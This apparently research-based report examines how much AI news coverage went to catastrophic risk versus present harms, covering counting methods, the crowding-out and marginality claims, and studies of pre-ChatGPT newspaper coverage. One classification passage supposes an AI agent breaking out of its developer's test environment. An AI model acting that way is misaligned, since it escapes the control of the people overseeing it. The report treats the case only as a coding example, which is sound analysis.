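# Catastrophic Risk and Present Harms in AI News: How Much Coverage Each Received

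## How the share of AI news given to each risk is measured

News about artificial intelligence (AI) covers both catastrophic risk and present harms. Catastrophic risk means human extinction, loss of human control over AI, or harm on a comparable scale. Present harms are those that people attribute to AI already in use, such as discrimination, job loss, misinformation and privacy violations. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, some critics have argued that stories about catastrophe pushed out stories about present harms (the crowding-out claim), while others hold that catastrophe remained a small part of AI news (the marginality claim). Researchers have tried to test both claims by counting articles.

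The division into two groups is common. Fabrizio Gilardi, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and three co-authors drew it in an article on generative AI, which produces text and images. According to a summary by one co-author's university, Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), they found one narrative about the danger of systems beyond human control and another that gives deepfakes, environmental harm and unequal access priority over speculative long-term risks. They also found a narrative that combines both sets of risks, so a single news article can belong to both groups. Many researchers write "existential risk" where this report uses the broader term "catastrophic risk", and they usually mean extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

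### Counting articles

Researchers measure each risk's share of coverage through content analysis, which means sorting a defined set of texts into categories by fixed rules and counting the texts in each. A researcher chooses outlets and dates, collects every article that contains certain keywords, defines each category and has coders apply the definitions. The coders may be people or, in several recent studies, a language model whose answers people have checked on a sample. Two people usually label some of the same texts independently, and the researcher calculates how much they agree beyond what chance would produce, because frequent disagreement means the definitions are too loose.

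Even a careful coder makes mistakes, and they matter most for rare topics. In an invented example where 50 of 1,000 articles mention extinction, a coder who finds all 50 but also wrongly tags 3 percent of the other 950 will report about 79 articles, or nearly 8 percent instead of the true 5 percent.

Communication researchers care about such counts because of agenda setting, the theory that the issues that get the most news coverage become the issues the public thinks important. *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) recounts the classic test, which compared the prominence of five campaign issues in the news with the importance the audience gave them. *Measuring the Media Agenda* (Atkinson, Lovett and Baumgartner, 2014) points out that influence also runs the other way, since journalists cover what politicians and the public already worry about.

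The measured share can depend on which outlets are counted. Atkinson and colleagues ran keyword searches on 90 topics in 12 American news sources, with up to 30 years of data, to check whether coverage rose and fell together across outlets. It did for topics that drew heavy attention or had sudden spikes, so one major newspaper can reasonably represent the rest on those topics. It did not for topics with steadily low attention. A risk that appears in a few percent of AI articles may well be such a topic, so a count from a single newspaper is weak evidence about the news in general, except during a surge in coverage.

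### Share and volume

Volume of coverage is the number of articles that mention a risk, and share of coverage is the percentage of a stated set of articles that mention it. One can rise while the other falls.

Suppose that newspapers publish 1,000 articles about AI in one year, and 80 of them, or 8 percent, mention bias. Two years later AI has become a major story, and the same newspapers publish 10,000 articles about it, of which 500 mention bias. The share has fallen to 5 percent because the total grew tenfold, while the number of articles mentioning bias grew just over sixfold. A critic could say that bias lost ground and an editor could say that the paper has never written so much about it, and both would have their arithmetic right. We also can't tell from these figures what the other 9,500 articles covered. They might be warnings about extinction, or stories about product launches and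 stock prices.

*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) shows a smaller gap of this kind in real data from companies' annual reports. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of reports that mention AI risk rose about fifteen-fold, from 2.8 to 41.2 percent. The number of such reports rose more, about twenty-three-fold, from 28 to 643, because the collection also grew.

Whether to use volume or share depends on the question. A reader who wants to know whether journalists stopped investigating biased hiring software needs the volume, while share is the better guide to what someone who reads a handful of AI articles a week is likely to see.

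### What the percentage is a percentage of

The denominator is the number of articles a researcher divides by to get a share. Some researchers divide by all AI articles, some only by those that report a harm, and a few by everything a newspaper printed. Depending on the denominator, the 500 bias articles in the example can produce very different percentages. The table also uses invented numbers. It assumes that 2,500 of the 10,000 AI articles report at least one harm, that those 2,500 articles mention 4,000 harms in total, and that each of the 500 bias articles mentions bias once.

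| Denominator | Size | Share for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Every article in the newspapers, on any subject | 500,000 | 0.1% |
| All AI articles | 10,000 | 5% |
| AI articles that report a harm | 2,500 | 20% |
| All the harms those articles mention | 4,000 | 12.5% |

Published studies use different denominators. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market* (2026) reports AI-risk articles as a yearly share of articles in the Wall Street Journal. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) reports some figures as a share of articles that report a negative impact of AI, and others as a share of the impacts themselves. Existential risk accounts for 7.24 percent of those articles and 3.45 percent of the impacts. Anyone comparing percentages from different studies has to check the denominators first.

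The last two rows of the table differ because one article can mention several harms. Most researchers use multi-label coding, which counts an article under every risk it mentions. A feature on chatbots might count once each under bias, job loss and extinction. The shares of articles can therefore add up to more than 100 percent. In the table's example, they add up to 160 percent because 2,500 articles have 4,000 labels.

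How coders label articles affects whether a falling share is evidence of crowding out. If they had to give each article a single label, the shares would always total 100 percent, so any rise in the share for catastrophic risk would force another share down, even if editors had not cut coverage of any other risk. With multi-label coding, an article can count toward more than one risk, so a reporter who adds a paragraph on extinction to a story about bias does not lower the count for bias. A risk's share can still fall, however, if the total number of articles grows faster than the number that cover that risk.

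### Prominence

Most counts of AI risk coverage leave out prominence, which is the weight an outlet gives a story through its position, length or headline. In these counts, a magazine cover story about the end of humanity adds one article, the same as a business story that mentions in its nineteenth paragraph that some scientists fear this outcome.

Prominence seems to matter to audiences. Barabas and Jerit (2009), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Media Coverage on Policy-Specific Knowledge*, matched 23 American opinion surveys with six weeks of earlier coverage by the Associated Press, USA Today and CBS Evening News. For each policy fact in the surveys, they measured volume (the number of stories containing the fact), breadth (whether both newspapers and television carried the topic) and prominence (whether USA Today ran a story on the front page or CBS aired it before the first commercial).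 Volume influenced what people knew, but it was not the most important influence. Breadth and prominence predicted knowledge better than demographic characteristics did. The surveys tested knowledge of facts about matters such as health care and gun control, so the result applies to worry about AI only by analogy.

A count that ignores prominence could be biased in either direction. A share of a few percent understates how much coverage of extinction people take in if the topic gets covers and opening segments, and overstates it if the topic mostly appears as a stock sentence near the end of articles about something else. Researchers can tell which is the case only if they record the position and length of the coverage.

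### Articles that are hard to sort

Most articles about AI harms fit easily into one group or the other, but some do not, including several on the most disputed subjects. Two published lists of categories show how coders handle these articles. Allaham and colleagues developed one while sorting news from 27 countries. The other comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, applies the MIT list to news from six countries.

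AI-assisted weapons are the clearest example of a risk that is hard to classify. Suppose a newspaper reports that a chatbot gave usable advice on making a dangerous virus. The possible harm is catastrophic, but it would come from a person misusing a product already on sale. The 27-country list puts weapon development under "content safety", along with hate speech and sexual images. The MIT list has two places for it, one for malicious people who build weapons with AI and one for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. A reader who looks only at the figure for existential risk would miss the article.

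News about unemployment can describe a present harm or predict a future one. A report on translators who lost work last year describes a present harm. A forecast that far more capable systems will leave most adults without a job is about AI that does not yet exist. It predicts an enormous upheaval, but nobody need die and people might stay in control, so strictly it counts as neither a present harm nor a catastrophic risk. Both lists include such forecasts in the same category as the report on translators, under economic or employment risks, so a total for "present harms" can contain a good deal of prediction.

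Election deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images of candidates, belong with present harms once they are in circulation. On the MIT list, however, a deliberate campaign to mislead voters goes under "malicious actors and misuse", while "misinformation" covers false material that an AI system produces inadvertently. Using the misinformation figure to measure deepfake coverage therefore gives too low a number.

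Another case is an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision) breaking out of its developer's closed test environment. The breakout is a real event, but it makes the news largely because of what it suggests about human control. Coders using the MIT list would probably place it under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a category that also includes software that is merely unreliable. The 27-country study's written definition of existential risk mentions only extinction and the collapse of civilisation, which would exclude the breakout. But when Allaham and colleagues describe what they found in that category, they include loss of control and AI that acts against human interests.

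No rule conclusively settles how to classify borderline articles, but researchers can publish their definitions and report the share with and without those articles. If 300 of 10,000 AI articles are plainly about catastrophe and another 400 are borderline (invented numbers), the share is between 3 and 7 percent.

### What evidence of crowding out would need

The idea that one subject displaces another assumes that space for news is limited. Zhu called this a zero-sum theory of agenda setting. He argued that a new issue had to replace an old one because a network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories and the front page of the New York Times had room for about eight. Zhu also asked whether this "news-pie" could grow, and thought that cable channels and specialist magazines had already increased the volume of material, though perhaps not the number of issues on the agenda. News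 websites have no 22-minute limit, but reporters' hours and readers' patience are still limited, so competition between AI stories is plausible but can't be assumed. When Zhu tested the theory on public concern about the federal deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession, he found that some issues competed with each other, while in other cases one issue drew attention from another without losing any to it.

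When coverage of one story falls after a rival story arrives, the timing suggests that the rival caused the fall but does not prove it. Pew Research Center's *The Media’s Olympics* reports that the presidential race filled 29 percent of the space and airtime for news in the six weeks before the 2008 Games and 23 percent during them. The Games probably caused some of that drop, but campaigns also have quiet weeks, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two causes.

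An estimate of how much coverage there would have been otherwise is missing. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg found a way to make such an estimate for foreign disasters. They first compared two storms of similar size that struck India about a year apart. American network news covered the one that struck when little else was happening and ignored the one that coincided with a school shooting near Atlanta. Because two storms are weak evidence, they also studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002, comparing those that fell during the Olympics or other heavy news with those that did not. The dates of the Olympics are unrelated to how deadly a foreign disaster is, so if disasters during the Games get less attention than equally severe ones at other times, the competing news is the likely reason. They concluded that competing news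 did crowd out disaster coverage, and that victims were less likely to receive American relief as a result.

AI news rarely allows such a clean comparison. The release of a powerful new model can prompt warnings about extinction and articles about layoffs and fake images in the same week, so both counts rise for the same reason. A convincing test would require a burst of extinction coverage whose timing was unrelated to bias or jobs. Researchers would then compare the number of present-harm articles in those weeks with a forecast based on earlier weeks, or with the number in outlets that largely ignored the extinction story.

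The invented example shows why the comparison is needed. Articles on bias rose from 80 to 500. Without the talk of extinction, there might have been 700, in which case it crowded out 200 articles even though the volume grew sixfold. Or there might have been only 400, in which case it added 100. The observed share of articles on bias is 5 percent in both cases. A low share for catastrophic risk doesn't rule out crowding out either, since the 200 missing articles amount to 2 percent of the 10,000, and a topic with a share of 3 or 4 percent could have displaced them.

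## The two claims about AI news

The crowding-out claim joins three statements:

1. Catastrophic risk took up much of the news about AI.
2. Present harms got less coverage than they would otherwise have had.
3. The coverage of catastrophic risk caused that shortfall.

Coverage of extinction crowded out coverage of present harms only if three things are true: newspapers wrote a great deal about extinction, they covered present harms less than they otherwise would have, and the first caused the second. Present harms might have received less coverage for another reason, such as editors' preference for product launches.

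Critics rarely state the claim this way. Most call talk of catastrophe a "distraction", which can mean that it takes up space in the news, that reporters quote the wrong experts, or that governments work on the wrong laws. Some also mean that readers worry less about present harms after hearing about extinction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this distraction hypothesis in experiments with 10,800 people and found no consistent evidence for it.

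The worry is older than ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in August 2022, experts said that stories about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might distract the public from pressing issues. One said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to talk about, which doesn't prove that it poses the greatest risk.

### Space in the news

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the environmental costs and biases of language models. The paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research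 Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* blames AI's "real and present" harms on the people and corporations that deploy it.

PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes academics whose work the letter cited. The harms they listed were exploited workers and stolen data, an explosion of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations but thought that its "fearmongering and AI hype" steered discussion towards imaginary digital minds. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reposted the same day, they were also dismayed by "the positive media coverage" the letter had received. Counting articles can't settle this complaint because it concerns the tone of coverage as well as its direction. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another academic whose work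 the letter cited, came closer to a claim about quantity, telling Reuters that some very important risks short of extinction "don't receive the same kind of Hollywood-level attention".

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including the heads of leading AI companies. In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial compared extinction talk to "a magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention from the real issues (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, Price, 2024). According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), it also objected that doomsday talk encourages nations to race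 each other in developing AI and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

*AI and the falling sky*, a paper by five ethicists (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024), argues that existential risk grabs headlines, so people amplify it and give it too much weight, which diverts attention from immediate threats. In a University of Washington press release about the paper, *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Nancy Jecker suggests that outlets looking for clicks are tempted to emphasise distant disaster.

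The mechanism is plausible, but the paper is an ethical argument, not a study of newspapers. The figure highlighted in the press release is that authors with industry ties produced 71 percent more publications on AI ethics than academics did between 2014 and 2022. This measures scholarship, not how much space editors gave each subject. Jecker and colleagues also list more neglected subjects than most critics do, including the benefits of AI and threats to humanity unrelated to AI, such as drug-resistant microbes. They want people to take existential risk seriously alongside everything else, which is a milder position than Nature's.

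Critics were still making the claim in 2025 and 2026, though they did not always blame the same people. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the existential-risk thesis an "ideological distraction" from concentrated computing power and from surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from personal data. In January 2026 Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) reported Bender's view that the media had created stories of AI ending humanity, while the immediate risks were more concerning. By May Bender was blaming the companies, telling the BBC that AI firms were saying "look over here" while environmental destruction and labour exploitation went on, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). A company can want to change the subject and fail, so evidence about its motives does not show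 what reporters wrote.

### Who reporters quote

Another version of the claim is that the number of articles about extinction matters less than who is quoted in AI news. Flux (2023) complained that elite media turn mostly to the AI industry and marginalise people who know the technology's effects at first hand. Most studies would count a story about biased hiring software as coverage of a present harm even if it quoted only the software's maker, but under this version of the claim the story would still be an example of the problem.

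In a 2023 essay for the magazine Undark, which The Wire Science republished, law professor Ryan Calo offered two reasons why people who build AI would warn that it might kill everyone. The first is that a hypothetical threat is cheap to address. A few white papers, workshops and donations might be enough, while fixing bias, surveillance and job displacement costs a lot of money. The second is that a technology that could end humanity sounds too important to ignore. As Calo put it, "Doomsaying is great marketing." He still believed that most of the signatories were sincere. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at DAIR, was more critical in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, calling the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm".

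Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of existential risk made executives prominent. The statement's signatories also included academics, politicians and people from civil society. Technology executives' money and influence would make them prominent in most policy debates, and tobacco and energy executives, who were just as prominent, usually played risks down. This argument about the cause is fair, but it doesn't settle whether reporters gave critics too little room, which only a count of the people quoted could show.

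### Policy attention

Many statements of the claim are about governments and mention the news only in passing, if at all. In the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, managing director Sarah Myers West objected that the pause letter's focus on hypothetical risks distracted from regulation and enforcement needed now. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Bender accused corporate laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They said regulators should look at harms such as wrongful arrests, wage theft and housing discrimination.

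Bills, budgets and enforcement cases are the evidence for this version. Swoboda and colleagues looked at some of it when they turned the critics' reasoning into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives dominate policy discussions and call for self-regulation.
- Companies frame public debate around the future.
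- Politicians concentrate on laws for AI that does not exist yet.

The other premise is that talk of existential risk, if it has these effects, distracts from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, the authors asked whether it was happening, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

They found the argument largely unsupported. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT's success was a simpler explanation for both the funding and the fear. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. They acknowledged some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased and toxic material from training data helps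 with present harms but might do little to prevent a catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues give few policy examples, most of them American, and one of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. More importantly, the four effects do not include a fall in coverage of present harms, so refuting them does not refute the claim about news space. On public interest in present harms, Swoboda and colleagues rely on Grunewald's *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a 2023 reply to the critics.

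### Whether one concern must cost the other

Much of the disagreement is about whether attention is scarce. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, argued that Nature's editors had absurdly assumed that people can't worry about two things at once. They also thought the two kinds of risk were connected. If algorithms that keep people hooked on their devices are worsening a mental health crisis, they said, society will find every other threat harder to deal with. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told reporters that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

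Calo's answer was that people can attend to both in theory, but in practice "money and attention are finite", and that the Center's own statement had asked for extinction to be a "priority", which implies that something else comes lower. Price agrees that time and money are limited, but sees this as a reason to study the risks together, because separate specialists would duplicate work.

Price mainly argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, so experts' warnings about extinction deserve a hearing even if the odds are low. This is a reason to cover catastrophic risk, but it doesn't establish how much coverage the risk should get or whether that coverage displaced other stories. Readers can care about both extinction and biased software, but a reporter with time for only one story has to choose between them.

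### The "AI panic"

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who studies how the media cover technology, makes a separate complaint in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. Weiss-Blatt describes the coverage in 2023 as "mass hysteria" and attributes it to two overlapping movements: rationality, which grew up around online forums devoted to better reasoning, and effective altruism, whose members try to direct charity to where it does the most good. Weiss-Blatt credits three donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, with the spread of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk, and says that news stories rarely mentioned them.

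Weiss-Blatt's main charge is that reporters repeated warnings without telling readers where they came from. When a story raises fears of AI out of control, Weiss-Blatt wants journalists to ask who is warning, what ideas shaped the warning and who pays for the work. Weiss-Blatt is most concerned about bad policy, including bans on private AI development and the shutting down of open-source models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues on Stochastic Parrots wanted tighter regulation of the companies, so the two complaints are about the same coverage but have different policy aims. They do overlap on one point, since the Reuters Institute's summary of Weiss-Blatt's work includes the charge that extinction stories divert attention from discrimination, inequality and environmental damage.

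Weiss-Blatt cites several articles as evidence that doom attracts readers. A Guardian journalist reported that a piece on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. The investor Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. A New York Times reporter's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot became one of the paper's most-read stories ever, according to Microsoft's chief technology officer.

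These figures give editors an obvious motive, but they are weaker evidence that stories about catastrophe did better than stories about present harms. The Guardian comparison was between disaster and good news, and the Bing story was about a strange product already in use. None of the examples compares an extinction story with one about biased software.

The Abundance Institute's *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* also blames news coverage for fuelling panic, but its complaint is about the quality of debate. It argues that scare tactics "crowd out" reasoned deliberation about AI's future.

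### The marginality claim

People make the marginality claim for two reasons. Some media researchers think most AI news is promotional, which leaves limited room for coverage of catastrophic risk. Some journalists think their colleagues don't take the most powerful future systems seriously enough.

Rasmus Nielsen gives the researchers' case in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, which he wrote as director of the Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford. The studies he reviews mostly do not support technologists' long-standing private complaint that coverage was relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots. When J. Scott Brennen and colleagues mapped British coverage in 2018, nearly 60 percent of articles were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice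 as many as from universities. A Canadian team found that newspapers treated AI more as business news than as science, and quoted very few critics.

The broadest evidence in the article is a review of 30 published studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors. With some exceptions, those studies found that AI coverage had increased strongly and came with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

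This supports the marginality claim only indirectly. If a tenth of AI articles were about extinction and the rest were enthusiastic reports on new products, a researcher would still call the coverage largely positive. Nielsen also notes that the British and Canadian work mostly came before the boom in generative AI. An early study of British headlines about ChatGPT found that they alternated between great promise and imminent danger, which Nielsen thinks is perhaps closer to Weiss-Blatt's description. For the later period, the Hertie School's summary reports that 46 percent of articles on generative AI were negative and that positive coverage had declined. Negative articles are not necessarily about catastrophe, but the cheerful tone of the 2010s may not have lasted.

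Industry already supplied a large share of sources and led the coverage in 2018, five years before company executives signed the extinction statement. The statement therefore can't have created the companies' advantage in being quoted, though it may have added to it. Nielsen largely agrees with Gebru that news organisations hype AI. Bender treats warnings about all-powerful machines as another unsupported claim of power by the companies. A critic can therefore accept that AI news is mostly promotional and still object to extinction stories as a form of promotion.

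The journalists' case is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs as well as people across a wide range of tasks. In *The media reckons with AGI*, Shakeel Hashim urged newsrooms to stop treating it as "a fringe concern" and compared coverage of it to that of climate change. In his account, journalists spent decades giving false balance to a settled question after the NASA scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate about warming in 1988. Hashim's colleague at the Tarbell Center, which trains reporters to cover AI, wrote in *The Case for Journalism on AI* that many outlets dismiss talk of AGI as marketing. When a reader objected that scepticism about AGI is legitimate, the colleague agreed but still found most coverage too credulous or too dismissive.

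AGI and catastrophe are different subjects, and an article about AGI might be entirely about wages. In the post, Hashim also estimated that about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time, which is relevant to both claims. With so few specialists, time spent on extinction quite likely reduces the time available for other stories, which makes crowding out more plausible even if catastrophe is a small subject. However, AI was one of the few topics on which newsrooms were trying to expand, and general reporters write about it too.

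By early 2026 some people thought the subject had faded. Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduces an interview from 24 March with Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to the introduction, existential risk had seemed to be all anyone in AI wanted to talk about a few years earlier. Then people began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties, and "we moved on". Soares still expected extinction if development continued on its course. The programme itself attributes the change to familiarity dulling the fear, but it relies on an impression and gives no count of coverage. If the impression is right, catastrophe dominated in 2023 and was marginal by March 2026, so each claim might hold for a different year. People were making both claims again when extinction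 coverage surged that September.

### Four narratives about generative AI

*We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI* (Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) divides the public argument into four narratives. Three focus on existential risk, immediate risks and a balance of the two. The fourth is the "effective accelerationist" narrative that AI's benefits far outweigh its dangers, the existential risk is zero or close to it, and developers should move fast.

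The crowding-out claim belongs to the immediate-risks narrative, which includes the charge that talk of distant threats is a distraction. Price and Connelly's reply to Nature fits the balanced narrative. Weiss-Blatt shares the accelerationists' low opinion of extinction warnings but also wants less talk of utopia, and so is harder to place.

Counting narratives would give different results from counting the risks that articles mention. Nature's editorial has "doomsday" in its headline but tells readers to stop talking about it. A coder who records every risk mentioned would probably count the editorial under both catastrophic risk and present harms, although its purpose was to move attention from the first to the second. Criticism of extinction coverage can therefore add to the total for extinction coverage. To measure how often newspapers promoted the fear, and not just how often they mentioned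 it, a researcher also has to record each article's position.

### What a count of articles should show

If coverage of catastrophic risk crowded out coverage of present harms, catastrophic risk should have a substantial share of AI articles, at least around the open letters of spring 2023. Articles on bias, jobs or misinformation should be scarcer than forecast in those weeks, especially at outlets that gave extinction more space. If coverage of catastrophic risk did fade before March 2026, coverage of present harms should have recovered as it faded. A falling share for present harms would not be enough to show crowding out, because a surge in product news would also lower that share.

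If catastrophic risk was a marginal topic, its share of all AI articles should be small at most outlets and in most months, and any surges should be short. There is no agreed figure for "small", and readers may disagree about whether 7 percent is marginal when privacy got 4 percent. Search terms could also mislead researchers. Weiss-Blatt observes that campaigners moved from "human extinction" towards phrases like "catastrophic dual-use" and "national security", so a search for "extinction" might show a decline when only the vocabulary had changed.

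Both claims could be false. If 30 percent of AI articles in some year mentioned catastrophe, while coverage of present harms grew as fast as earlier trends predicted, catastrophe would be a major subject that had not displaced present harms. Both could also be partly true, if catastrophe accounted for 4 percent of the year's articles but 25 percent for three weeks after an open letter, and stories about bias became scarcer in those weeks. The studies of promotional coverage may point to another explanation, that launches, share prices and company announcements took the space that either kind of risk might have had.

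## AI news before ChatGPT and in the six months after

We can't tell whether catastrophic risk displaced other subjects in AI news after November 2022 without knowing what the news covered before then. Several research teams had counted this coverage, but their results are hard to combine because each team drew up its own list of risks, and one list had no category for extinction.

### Five American newspapers, 2009 to 2018

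Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, searched USA Today, the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Post and the Washington Post for the phrase "artificial intelligence". They found 2,485 articles from January 2009 to mid-September 2018, more than half of them in the New York Times. They sampled 399, keeping the same mix of newspapers and years. Three graduate students recorded the topics, risks and benefits in the sample and rated how specifically the articles discussed each risk or benefit.

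Business was the main topic of 35.1 percent of the articles, and science and technology of 23.6 percent. Slightly more articles mentioned a benefit (52.9 percent) than a risk (47.6 percent). The risks mentioned most often were the technology's shortcomings, lost jobs and threats to privacy. A shortcoming, such as a voice assistant misunderstanding questions, is not always a harm, so the 47.6 percent figure overstates how many articles were about harm of any kind.

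The students also had a category for threats to human existence. Newspaper coverage was vague about this risk, runaway AI and unforeseeable dangers, and more specific about misuse, jobs and privacy. "Threats" was the main topic of 34 articles, or 8.5 percent, and ethics was the main topic of 25. The "threats" label could cover more than extinction, so the 8.5 percent doesn't measure coverage of catastrophic risk.

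Ethics became much more common near the end of the period, rising from 8.1 percent of the sampled articles in 2017 (about 10 of 123) to 26.8 percent in 2018 (about 38 of 142). Threats also reached their highest level in 2018, which suggests that the two subjects were not competing for space. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from a single year in a small sample, and many of the ethics articles only raised a general question in the title, introduction or final paragraph.

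### A list of risks without extinction

For *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) collected 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 by the New York Times, the Guardian and the technology sites Wired and Gizmodo. They searched the articles by computer for words associated with four "data risks". Two researchers checked the results by hand on 210 articles and found high agreement. An article could count under several risks, so the shares in the table overlap.

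| Risk | Examples of the words counted | Articles | Share of all articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data bias | discrimination, racism, sexism | 931 | 30.1% |
| Surveillance | privacy, privacy intrusion | 756 | 24.4% |
| Cyber-war and cybercrime | cyber-attack, cyber-crime | 621 | 20.0% |
| Information disorder | fake news, misinformation | 279 | 9.0% |

Nguyen and Hekman also report that, of the articles that name at least one of the four risks, 56.2 percent name data bias.

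Nguyen and Hekman's list of four risks did not include extinction. An essay arguing that superintelligent machines will kill everyone would count as an article with no risk in it, unless it also mentioned something like privacy or fake news. Bias was the most common of the four risks, but the result does not show whether it was more common than extinction. The 56.2 percent figure cannot be used to compare the two either, because its denominator would usually exclude an extinction essay. Anyone who treated the absence of extinction from this list as a baseline, and then counted extinction articles in 2023 with a different list, would find a surge even if coverage had not changed. Nguyen and Hekman call their list "not exhaustive", and it also omits lost jobs.

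A second part of their study offers some indirect evidence. A program sorted the articles into 14 groups by vocabulary, and the researchers named each group after its most typical words. The largest group, with 691 articles, was "Robots in Culture", whose typical words included "robot", "fiction" and "story". Weapons (110 articles) and the automation of labour (93) each formed a group, but extinction and loss of control did not. Extinction would probably have formed one if it had been a large subject with its own vocabulary. But the program put each article in only one group, so warnings about extinction could be scattered among articles on culture, research and government.

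Counting words can also mix up different meanings of the same word. The program counted 55.5 percent of the weapons articles as mentioning data bias, a higher share than in any other group except governance. Some of these articles may be about biased targeting systems. But writers on the ethics of war also use "discrimination" for the duty to tell soldiers from civilians, so the program may have counted articles about that duty as mentioning data bias.

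Before ChatGPT, references to these four present harms became more frequent over the decade and the tone of the articles became more critical, even though the number of AI articles peaked in 2018 and then fell.

Counts of AI news from before ChatGPT may understate coverage of present harms because of the search terms used. *Mapping AI issues in media through NLP methods* identifies two kinds of criticism that coexisted in a collection of press articles. One concerned everyday algorithms and was about bias, discrimination, surveillance and censorship. The other concerned robots and AI, and *AI critiques in the press* describes it as fear of their autonomy. The two had different vocabularies. A reporter who exposed a biased "algorithm" in 2016 might never have written "artificial intelligence", and a search for that phrase would miss the story.

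### The last year before ChatGPT

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied AI coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. They kept only articles with AI in the title or first paragraph, which left 208. Three graduate students coded the articles for 40 variables.

The most common complaint, found in 53 percent of the articles, was again that AI did not work well enough. Concerns about power and regulation appeared in 27 percent, bias and inequality in 25 percent, surveillance or privacy in 20 percent, and fake news in 9 percent. Only "a few" articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. This was probably 10 or fewer, because the chart of negative aspects includes every type that reached 5 percent and this one is not on it. A separate category for unforeseen risks and runaway AI, the closest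 to loss of control, reached 9 percent. The words "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and articles that used them tended to criticise them as hype.

The marginality claim holds for these three papers in the year before ChatGPT. They covered bias regularly but rarely covered extinction. Nine in ten articles focused on the present, and only five of the 208 were mainly about the future. AI coverage was also fairly low that year. The number of AI articles in the three papers had peaked in 2019 and then declined, and it did not surge until 2023, so a 2021–22 baseline may make the later change look larger than a 2019 baseline would.

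Vicsek and colleagues also looked at who was quoted, which some critics think matters more than the number of extinction stories. About three-quarters of the articles (155) quoted someone from a company, while eight quoted an activist. Of the 52 articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71 percent mainly emphasised benefits, compared with 12 percent of the 41 articles that quoted nobody with a stake.

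### Eighteen popular websites, before and after

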